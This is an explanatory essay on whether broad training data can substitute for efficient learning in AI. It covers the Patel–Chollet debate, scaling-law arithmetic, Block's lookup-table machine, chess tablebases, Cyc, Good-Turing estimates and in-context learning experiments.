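# Can training on almost every human task substitute for efficient learning?

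## Skill from data and skill from fast learning

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then use what it has learned to answer questions, write software or do office work. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words and pieces of words), and then on large collections of practice tasks. Models need far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill, but they can also take in far more examples than anyone could see in a lifetime. Researchers disagree about how far the extra examples make up for the less efficient learning.

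In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this question with François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet wanted to see models handle tasks unlike anything in their training data. Patel agreed that models rely on familiar material more than people do, but asked why that was a problem: "Why can't we just leverage the fact that they do get to see everything?"

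Chollet replied that nobody can train a model on everything it might meet, because the space of possible tasks is infinite. Even a model that has practised millions of tasks has seen zero percent of the total. Chollet put more emphasis on a second reason, which is that the world changes every day. A species in a static and predictable environment would not need intelligence, because evolution could encode fixed behaviour in its genes, as it has for many insects.

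About thirty-five minutes later, Patel returned to the subject and asked what good intelligence is if developers can use brute force on everything that supposedly requires it. Chollet conceded that brute force would be enough if life were a static distribution, meaning a fixed mix of situations that occur at fixed rates. He compared intelligence to finding a path across a partly hidden map, and said someone with complete information about the map could memorize every route. Patel then imagined a company that records every remote worker's screen, trains a model on the recordings and replaces all the workers. Chollet accepted that with memorization "you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution".

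That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Much of what remains is a factual question about how much of working life stays the same. Chollet insisted that every hour of every day contains more novelty than a language model could handle.

### What Chollet means by intelligence

Chollet's answers rest on a definition he had published five years earlier. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) equated intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. On this account, intelligence is how efficiently a system produces skill, not the skill itself. Chollet offers the definition as a useful one for people who want to build flexible machines, not as the only true one.

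*Scope* is the range of tasks that someone values and that the system can learn with suitable training. Chollet denies that any system is general without limit. People pack two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. They can find a near-shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but in experiments they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest route. "General" therefore means general across the tasks of human life.

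*Priors* are what the system has before it meets the task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, consisted of priors that its engineers had written in. People also start with many priors. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche recounts an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the visual cues in a simple platform video game, so that players could no longer tell ladders from hazards. The time players took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Much of what looks like quick learning in the ordinary game is knowledge the players already had.

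*Experience* is the practice, or data, the system gets on the task itself. If two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, Chollet considers the one that ends up more skilled to be more intelligent.

*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the test departs from the practice, and here Chollet gives a formula. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest computer program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it gets $t$ for free. Then

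$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

where TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations, and Sol is the shortest one that passes the test. A value near 0 means that whatever fits the practice will pass the test almost unchanged. A value near 1 means that the practice solution is nearly useless and the system has to supply the rest. No algorithm can compute $H$ in general, so the ratio works better as a way of thinking than as an instrument.

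Chollet's objection to data-hungry systems is that unlimited data lets developers "buy" skill. His example is a lookup table that answers each new input with the response stored for the most similar old one. The table generalizes by a small, fixed amount, because inputs close to a stored one still get a sensible answer. Yet it can master any video game if someone samples the game's situations densely enough and stores a good action for each. Each new entry increases the table's skill at that game but does not improve its ability to learn a different one. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table, though he allowed that adding data is a fair strategy for anyone whose end goal is skill at the task.

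A rival school treats that allowance as central and judges a system by what it can do. One popular version of this view defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to automate most economically valuable work. In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the organization that runs Chollet's puzzle benchmark, calls this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist, in a passage highlighted by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, counters that much of this case depends on benchmark scores, and that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions.

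For questions about AI's effect on jobs or safety, the performance view offers the better measure. A machine that does an accountant's work has the same effect on accountants however it acquired the skill. Chollet's definition is useful as a testable prediction about where skill gained from training data will stop being enough.

### Slow in training, quick in a session

"Learns inefficiently" can mean two things. Training efficiency is how little data a system needs to gain a skill while training adjusts its weights. In-session learning, which researchers call in-context learning, is what a trained model picks up from the material in front of it during one session, with its weights unchanged. A model can be very poor at the first and good at the second. Knoche points out that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from a single example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after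 reading the documentation once, and follow a codebase's local conventions within a session.

In 2024, Patel raised the example of Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and dictionary for that language. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. Even if that explanation is right, the translation can still be useful to the language's speakers.

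Under this definition, whether the model learned efficiently depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the trained model as it arrives at the task, all the text it has read counts as priors, the grammar book is its experience, and it has learned a great deal from one book. If the system is the whole training process, the book is a tiny fraction of its experience, which also includes trillions of tokens of training text. ARC Prize defines prior knowledge as whatever an entity knows about a domain before it meets the task, which fits the first reading, but it limits its own puzzles to concepts that small children have so that a large stock of priors gives little advantage.

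In-session learning also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. If the harness doesn't store notes, the model can't use what it worked out in one session in the next. Two teams using different harnesses can therefore report different abilities for the same weights.

### Coverage and what can defeat it

Patel's question about "everything" needs a more exact form. Call a system's *coverage* the share of the tasks it meets in use that its training prepared it for, weighted by how often it meets each one. In symbols,

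$$\text{coverage} = \sum_t p(t)\,c(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the fraction of encounters that are task $t$, and $c(t)$ is 1 if training prepared the system for $t$ and 0 if it did not.

The weighting answers part of what Chollet said, because his "zero percent" is a share of tasks, while coverage is a share of encounters. Suppose a thousand common tasks make up 90 percent of the requests an assistant receives, and a million others make up the remaining 10 percent. Training on the thousand gives 90 percent coverage with only about 0.1 percent of the tasks. The other million are *rare tasks*, often called the long tail. Each is seldom met, but together they make up a sizeable share of all encounters. Coverage is harder to raise at this point, because each rare task that developers add increases it so little. Coverage also doesn't account for how serious a failure would be, so 90 percent is a bad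 score if the missing 10 percent includes the cases where failures kill people.

Novelty, adversaries and change can each reduce coverage. A *novel task* is one that a system cannot do by recalling or lightly adapting something in its training data. Novelty is a matter of degree, which is why Patel and Chollet could disagree about whether the same translation feat was new.

An *adversary* is an opponent who deliberately looks for situations the system handles badly. The averages in the formula don't help against an adversary, who chooses $p(t)$ and can put all of its weight on a gap. Chollet's 2019 example is OpenAI Five, a program that had trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beaten top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

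Coverage can also fall more slowly after training ends, even if the model stays the same, because the mix of tasks shifts or the right answer to an old task changes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a case in which AI systems cause the change themselves. Models know today's machine learning from millions of posts, tutorials and codebases. Once they invent better techniques, there will be no comparable body of text about the new ones, and the models may become worse than human researchers at using their own discoveries. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because AI can write new training material, though this takes resources. The paper also distinguishes coverage from having more data of the same kind and from having better demonstrations of the same skill. For example, a developer may have many finished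 financial spreadsheets but no data showing the steps of building one.

Some people base forecasts about AI on how much less efficiently models learn than humans do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, for example, lists data efficiency among the problems that stand between current models and human-level AI. If training on almost every human task can make up for inefficient learning in practice, that inefficiency is a weak reason to expect AI's effects or risks to be small.

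### The size of the gap

Patel returned to the subject two years after the interview. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour and so reaches adulthood on roughly 200 million tokens. That fits with sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, which gives 210 million. Leading models, by his estimate, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is the top of his own range. A hundred trillion tokens would be 500,000 times a person's total, and even ten trillion would be 50,000 times.

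One objection to the comparison is that evolution did the equivalent of training over billions of years. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which one or two percent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could have passed down good settings for learning and innate drives, but the genome is too small to hold learned weights. This refutes the strong version of the objection, but not Knoche's weaker version, that compact inherited biases may still save a learner a great deal of data.

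Another objection is that children see and touch as well as listen. Knoche estimates that a twelve-year-old has taken in about fifteen times as much information through the eyes as a large 2026 text corpus contains, even after a correction that cuts an earlier, much-quoted estimate by more than a factor of ten. But people blind from birth grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else, and so do deaf people who take in far fewer words than Patel's 200 million. The volume of sensory data is therefore unlikely to be what makes people quick learners. Patel adds that the gap between people and models persists after schooling, since an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a pretrained model still needs many experts for each added skill.

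Knoche thinks most of the apparent gap disappears under a fair comparison, and also names ways to get more from the same text. Training a model on a dataset four times lowers its error almost as much as training it once on four times as much data. Such methods reduce the need for new text, mostly in exchange for extra computation. Labs have had little reason to pay for that computation while new text was cheap.

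### Would a bigger model close it?

The most popular reply to Patel is that larger models learn more from each example, so making them twenty times larger might bring human-like efficiency. A human brain has 100 trillion or more connections, while a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion weights. A formula from 2022 can be used to check this argument.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted an equation to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. It bears the name of Chinchilla, the model they built with its help:

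$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published fit has $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

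Start from a model whose developers have split their computing budget well. Training costs about $6ND$ operations, so the budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$. The lowest loss for that budget comes where a small percentage increase in either would bring the same benefit:

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Rearranged, this makes the model penalty $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, or about 0.82 times. The two together come to 1.82 data penalties.

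Now let $N$ grow without limit. The model penalty disappears. To end up at the old loss, the data penalty may rise until it fills the space, which means it may grow by a factor of 1.82. Since that penalty depends on $D^{-\beta}$, the saving in data is

$$\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{\,1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

This is the source of Patel's statement that infinite parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. Making a model bigger can remove only the penalty from its limited size, which is less than half of the removable loss when model size and training data are well balanced.

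The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the data saving to a factor of about 7. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under their full equation, an infinitely large model would match its loss with about 190 billion tokens, still over 900 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. The more realistic twentyfold increase in parameters, from a balanced starting point, cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.

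These figures are rough because they extrapolate to an infinite model, far beyond any experiment. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla equation fits poorly at extreme sizes, because extra data helps large models more than small ones. To correct this, it raises the sum of the two penalties to a power $k$. This doesn't affect the argument, because holding the loss fixed still holds the sum fixed. Only new values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could change the answer. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also finds that the equation fits relatively poorly and argues for more flexible curves, but its refitted exponents again give a saving of about 7.

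If the two exponents are equal, the formula reduces to $2^{1/\beta}$. A thousandfold saving would then need exponents of about 0.1, and a millionfold saving about 0.05, but the fits give roughly 0.3. No plausible correction to the exponents would overturn Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

A more serious objection is to the equation's use of loss as its measure. One reader in the Dwarkesh Podcast's comment thread observed that people would be far worse than language models at predicting the next token, which makes loss a strange scale for comparing the two. Another noted that loss can map very unevenly onto useful abilities, so a small drop might carry a model past a threshold where it starts to learn much faster within a session. Both points are right, and they limit the calculation to training efficiency. It shows that adding parameters to the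 current recipe will not make a model need as little data as a person does. It does not set a ceiling on in-session learning or rule out a better recipe.

Developers have meanwhile kept supplying the data. Much of it now comes from *practice environments*, often called reinforcement learning (RL) environments. These are simulated workplaces, programs or games with a task and a scoring rule, in which a model learns by trial and error. A *verifier* automatically checks whether each answer or result is right, and training makes the model more likely to repeat its successful attempts. Patel notes that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice. The model also needs some chance of success before this training starts, so companies pay human experts to write examples in one field after another.

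Patel defends this way of learning on grounds of cost. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, and could then work on only one project at a time. A model learns once, and the cost is spread over billions of sessions. He writes that the labs are betting that the same tasks recur often across white-collar work. He doubts that this holds for every job, and would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, though he attributes that largely to AI making them more productive.

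## Attempts to prepare for every case in advance

At the limit, a system trained on everything would already hold the right response to every situation it will meet and would never have to learn. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system for conversation, and chess programmers built one for endgames. The Cyc project spent about four decades on a looser version for common sense, storing general facts from which a program could work out particular cases.

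### A stored reply to every remark

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

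An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations. Block imagines a very large team that lists them all and stores in a machine those in which one party's remarks make sense throughout. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next one. After each further remark from the judge, it picks a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the sentence that follows. Block judges that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every clever thing it types. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

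Block also gives a figure for the size of the table. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A cheaper version stores one fixed reply to each thing the judge might type, so that only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities. That still leaves $10^{750}$.

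A stricter count gives an even larger table. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) limits the judge to 10,000 common words, a few invented ones and 85 words a message. This allows about $10^{367}$ possible messages in a single turn, while the volume of the observable universe is about $10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being far smaller than any particle. McDermott puts the table for fifty turns at $10^{17{,}500}$ entries, though his own figures multiply to $10^{18{,}350}$.

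Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the calculation round and worked out how long a conversation the laws of physics would let such a machine survive. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 16.7 bits of information a second, so each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. With storage for $S$ bits, the machine lasts

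$$t = \frac{\log_2 S}{16.7}\ \text{seconds}$$

Filling the visible universe with one bit per cubic Planck length gives about 37 seconds. The true limit is about 27 seconds, because signals from distant storage could not arrive in time. A universe ten times older would raise the 37-second figure by only 0.6 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

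By the same formula, language model weights that fill five terabytes hold $4 \times 10^{13}$ bits, enough for less than three seconds of talk. Models converse sensibly for hours, so they cannot be looking up whole conversations, but they could still rely heavily on stored fragments. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of randomly labelled items, where there is no pattern to learn. They treat Block's machine as the sceptical explanation that evidence has to rule out, and argue that language models differ from it because they blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

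Block's answer to the objection about size is that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so he needs only a machine that is logically possible. McDermott's main objection is different. Suppose scientists had a program that correctly modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. The program can pass through only a finite number of states in an hour, so they could in principle work out its response to every possible input and store the results in a table. The table would then be a version of the program, rearranged for speed. McDermott argues that anyone who grants thoughts to the program has no good reason to deny them to the table.

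Block would presumably reply that the table only echoes the program's intelligence. He compares his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The dispute is hard to settle, but it is about whether to call the table intelligent. Both sides accept that a complete table would behave just like a person for the hour, and Chollet conceded the same to Patel about a static distribution.

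Two smaller points in the exchange matter more for the practical question. The first is that the table goes out of date. It would have no reply to a question about the latest news, so Block suggests either having it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for years or rebuilding it periodically. The second concerns shortcuts. Block thought that a smaller set of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott gives the example of a judge who types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with one storage slot for "the judge's name" needs one branch for all of them. McDermott excludes such devices from the thought experiment because, he argues, anyone who uses them is doing ordinary AI research. For building a working machine, though, the slot solves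 the problem, because it replaces an enormous number of stored cases with one general way of handling them.

### Chess endings

Chess can be covered completely when only a few pieces are on the board. An endgame table lists every legal position with a given number of pieces, including kings, and gives the result of each under best play. A computer builds the table backwards. It starts from checkmate positions, marks the positions from which a player can force one of those, and continues until there are none left to mark. Because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, the computer has to finish the smaller tables first.

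The seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's announcement on the free chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Compression reduces the storage needed to about a third of a bit per position. Within their range, the tables always get the best result the position allows, even where human experts don't know what to play. In one position, the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves of accurate play before it can make a winning capture.

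This is also one of the few cases where an adversary can't find a gap to exploit, because the table holds the right answer to every seven-piece position. Such a table is possible because the rules of chess never change, every position has a definite result, and a computer can establish that result without human help.

Tablebases become much harder to store with each added piece. There are about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* likewise reports that storage grows more than a hundredfold with each added piece. Lichess' *Op1*, posted in February 2026, says that full eight-piece tables "are not on the horizon". The whole game has about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, according to *John's Chess Playground*. At the same compression, storing them would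 take about $10^{30}$ times the space of the seven-piece tables.

Lichess instead released a partial eight-piece table, which shows why coverage has to be weighted by how often positions occur. The table covers only positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until someone makes a capture. This restriction keeps the calculation manageable, because any move without a capture leads to another position of the same kind. The table holds about $5 \times 10^{14}$ positions, only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A game starts with eight such pairs of pawns, and often one of them is still there near the end.

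One of those endings comes from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that one bishop move would have saved the game for Black. The new table gives the answer immediately. For positions outside the tables, chess engines such as Stockfish have to calculate, and they use the tables to decide which endings to aim for.

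### Common sense by hand

Daily life has no rulebook from which a computer could generate all the cases. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down facts that nearly everyone knows but rarely states, for example that water flows downhill and that people live for a single stretch of time. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) explained in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* why they thought this was the way to general intelligence.

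Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their evidence from expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Between 50 and 1,000 rules were often enough for competent work in a narrow field, but the programs failed badly outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They also imagine a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine could still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program with one fixed description of the machine could not adapt.

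Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis was that people cope with unexpected situations by falling back on more general knowledge or by drawing an analogy with something remote. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, think of water leaking from a pipe, or switch the circuit off and on. On this view, Cyc needed general knowledge from which an inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from stored statements, could work out individual cases without an entry for each one. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries would allow a trillion one-step inferences by combining entries in pairs.

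Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a person also knows about a million things. One calculation behind this estimate, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that people form four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought the program would then know enough to learn faster by reading than people could teach it by typing, and would later make discoveries of its own. They did not think the program could get through the first stage by learning, because a program that knows very little learns very slowly.

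In *CYC* (November 1995), Lenat reported about a million hand-written statements of common sense after a person-century of work. On a rough count, data entry had gone to plan with half the expected labour, although the 1987 forecast counted "frames", which are larger units than these statements. But the self-sustaining learning Lenat had promised never came. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project eventually reached about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is ten times the labour and four times the money of the original estimate.

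Cyc could draw useful conclusions that nobody had entered. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people must know each other because an organizational chart showed they had been desk neighbours some years before. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, emphasize that a user can also follow every step of a long Cyc argument and trace where each piece of knowledge came from. They propose combining this kind of reasoning with language models, whose answers are plausible but not always correct.

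Cyc could not easily extend its own coverage. The 2016 article also reports that, for each new customer, staff interviewed specialists and went through company documents to add what the system lacked. There is little independent evidence of its abilities. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the reception of Cyc outside its own company lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed.

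The result is strong evidence against writing knowledge in by hand, but much weaker evidence against breadth. Language models later acquired a far wider range of general knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong that learning was too slow for the first stage, but their account of why breadth helps in unexpected situations has held up better.

### How the unseen share shrinks

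A developer who collects examples will usually have covered some of what users ask for and missed the rest. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing part while working on German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take $n$ examples and count the kinds of task that appear in them exactly once. If that number is $N_1$, the Good-Turing estimate is

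$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If an assistant's log has 10,000 requests, and 300 of them are each the only one of their kind, then about 3 percent of future requests will be of kinds that are not in the log.

The share of examples whose task appears only once in a sample estimates the share of future requests that will involve unseen tasks. A task with frequency $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ examples with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Summing this over all tasks and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, the expected share of requests whose task would not appear in $n-1$ examples. In a large sample, one example more or less makes almost no difference. The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the sample, and it doesn't predict how a system will perform against an opponent who searches for gaps.

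How fast the unseen share falls depends on the rare tasks. Suppose the $k$-th most common task has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1. A small $a$ means that rare tasks make up a large part of the whole. After $n$ examples, a developer has probably seen the tasks whose frequency is above about $1/n$, which are those up to a rank proportional to $n^{1/a}$. The tasks beyond rank $K$ have a combined share proportional to $K^{-(a-1)}$. Putting the two together,

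$$\text{unseen share} \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

so halving it takes $2^{a/(a-1)}$ times as much data. Small differences in $a$ have very large effects:

| $a$ | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Unseen share after a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times | 11% |

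The last column assumes an endless list of tasks that follows the rule exactly, which no real job will do. Still, much of the disagreement between Patel and Chollet could come down to the exponent $a$. With $a = 2$, a determined company can collect nearly everything, but with $a = 1.2$, going from 11 percent to about 1 percent would take a trillion examples. The same calculation applies to companies that build practice tasks for office jobs, though the exponent may differ from job to job.

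The analysis so far assumes that one example is enough to cover a task. A system with poor training efficiency that needs 100 examples of each task needs roughly 100 times as much data for the same coverage. If the amount of data is fixed, the uncovered share rises about elevenfold when $a = 2$, but only a little more than doubles when $a = 1.2$. The smaller increase is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are so many rare tasks that even a learner that masters each one from a single example will keep meeting tasks it has never seen. Quick learning during training does not solve that problem, so the system has to handle some tasks without any examples.

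Long jobs make the problem harder. Take a job of 100 independent steps, each of which training has covered with probability 99 percent. The chance that it has covered all of them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To raise this to 90 percent, coverage of each step has to reach 99.9 percent, which means cutting the uncovered share to a tenth of its previous level. The table lists what that would take. Unfamiliar steps tend to come together in unfamiliar projects, so at the same average coverage, more jobs will contain no unfamiliar steps than the formula implies. A worker, human or machine, may also manage an uncovered step anyway, or notice the difficulty and ask.

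When training data contain only one example of some kind, the data don't show whether it is a mistake or the only representative of a rare kind that will come back. Vitaly Feldman (2020) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when rare kinds make up enough of the data, a learning program has to memorize such examples, including the useless ones, to reach the lowest possible error. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They found pairs of unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where memorizing the first made the network much more likely to classify the second correctly. Memorizing is therefore often part of generalizing well to rare cases, but it helps only when the training data contained something similar enough.

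### Parts and wholes

The calculation treats every task as separate, which is true of Block's table but not of most skills. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't include 13 × 12. A child who knows the products of single digits and the procedure for carrying can multiply numbers of any length. Similarly, 1,000 parts make a billion ordered triples, so a model that has learned the parts and can join any three of them is prepared for a billion tasks after practising only 1,000.

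If most rare tasks are unusual combinations of common parts, a task can be new as a whole while containing nothing that training has missed. This is a strong answer to Chollet's remark that any amount of training covers zero percent of the possible tasks. The Good-Turing estimate still applies, but to the parts rather than to whole tasks. How much this helps depends on whether models recombine the parts they have learned, and the best early evidence was discouraging.

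In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that connect images with text, including both classifiers and image generators. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts occurred in five training datasets and compared the counts with the models' performance on each concept. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in examples. These models had a reputation for recognizing things without specific training, but the study showed that much of this ability tracked how often those things had appeared in their data. The models are much weaker than current ones, so the results are outdated as a measure of what AI can do. The study also tested concepts mostly one at a time, so it left open how well models handle familiar concepts in new combinations.

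*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) later took up that question for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions. It tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the training data. How often each object had appeared separately in that data accurately predicted the model's performance on these images. CLIP had learned the objects individually and could combine them in new ways, although the frequency of each object still mattered, as Udandarao and colleagues would expect.

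Unusual combinations of familiar objects were still harder to recognize than usual ones, though far from impossible. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated images of paired objects and compared pairs that usually go together with pairs that rarely do. After adjusting for how common each object was, they found that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the least usual pairs than for the most usual. Both results come from recognizing objects in pictures, which is very different from combining the steps of an audit or a proof.

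Problem solving poses a further difficulty that doesn't show up in recognition tasks. The objects in a picture are already there together, but someone solving a problem has to choose which parts to combine. Perhaps a handful of a billion triples are useful for the problem at hand, and trying them all would defeat the purpose. Cyc's trillion possible inferences raised the same difficulty. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe how an early program, Dendral, used knowledge to narrow the possibilities. Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. For one formula, there were 42,867,912 ways to connect the atoms if the program considered only the geometry. Rules about chemical bonds cut that to about 14.7 million, and rules of thumb for reading one kind of measurement brought it below 1.3 million. Adding rules of thumb for another kind of measurement left a single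 candidate.

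## When training on many tasks teaches a model to learn new ones

Dendral's programmers gave it the chemical knowledge that narrowed its search. A model might instead develop such methods itself, if training on many different tasks pushes it towards a general way of working out new ones. Patel and Chollet discussed broad training as a substitute for learning quickly, but it may also produce a model that learns quickly. Developers would then need to train a model on enough varied tasks, without covering every rare one.

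### Regression from a limited stock of tasks

The clearest experiment on this uses a setting much simpler than language. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to do linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example of the task consists of eight random inputs, $x$, and one output:

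$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed within a sequence, so anything it infers about $w$ is in-session learning.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks, $M$, in the transformer's training. They drew $M$ lists from a bell curve and generated every training sequence from those lists. The total stayed at 128 million sequences, so a smaller $M$ meant more sequences per task. They then tested the transformer on new lists from the same bell curve.

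They compared its predictions with two reference solutions. The first assumes that $w$ is one of the $M$ training lists. It checks how well each list fits the examples so far and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the total squared error that training list $w_i$ would have made on those examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks, but on a new task this method can only return a blend of stored lists, so it is similar to Block's table.

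The second is ridge regression, which fits $w$ directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards small values:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the inputs so far and $y$ the outputs. Ridge regression uses no stored tasks, and it is the best possible method when $w$ could be any list from the bell curve. It does a little worse on the training tasks because it makes no use of the fact that there are only $M$ of them.

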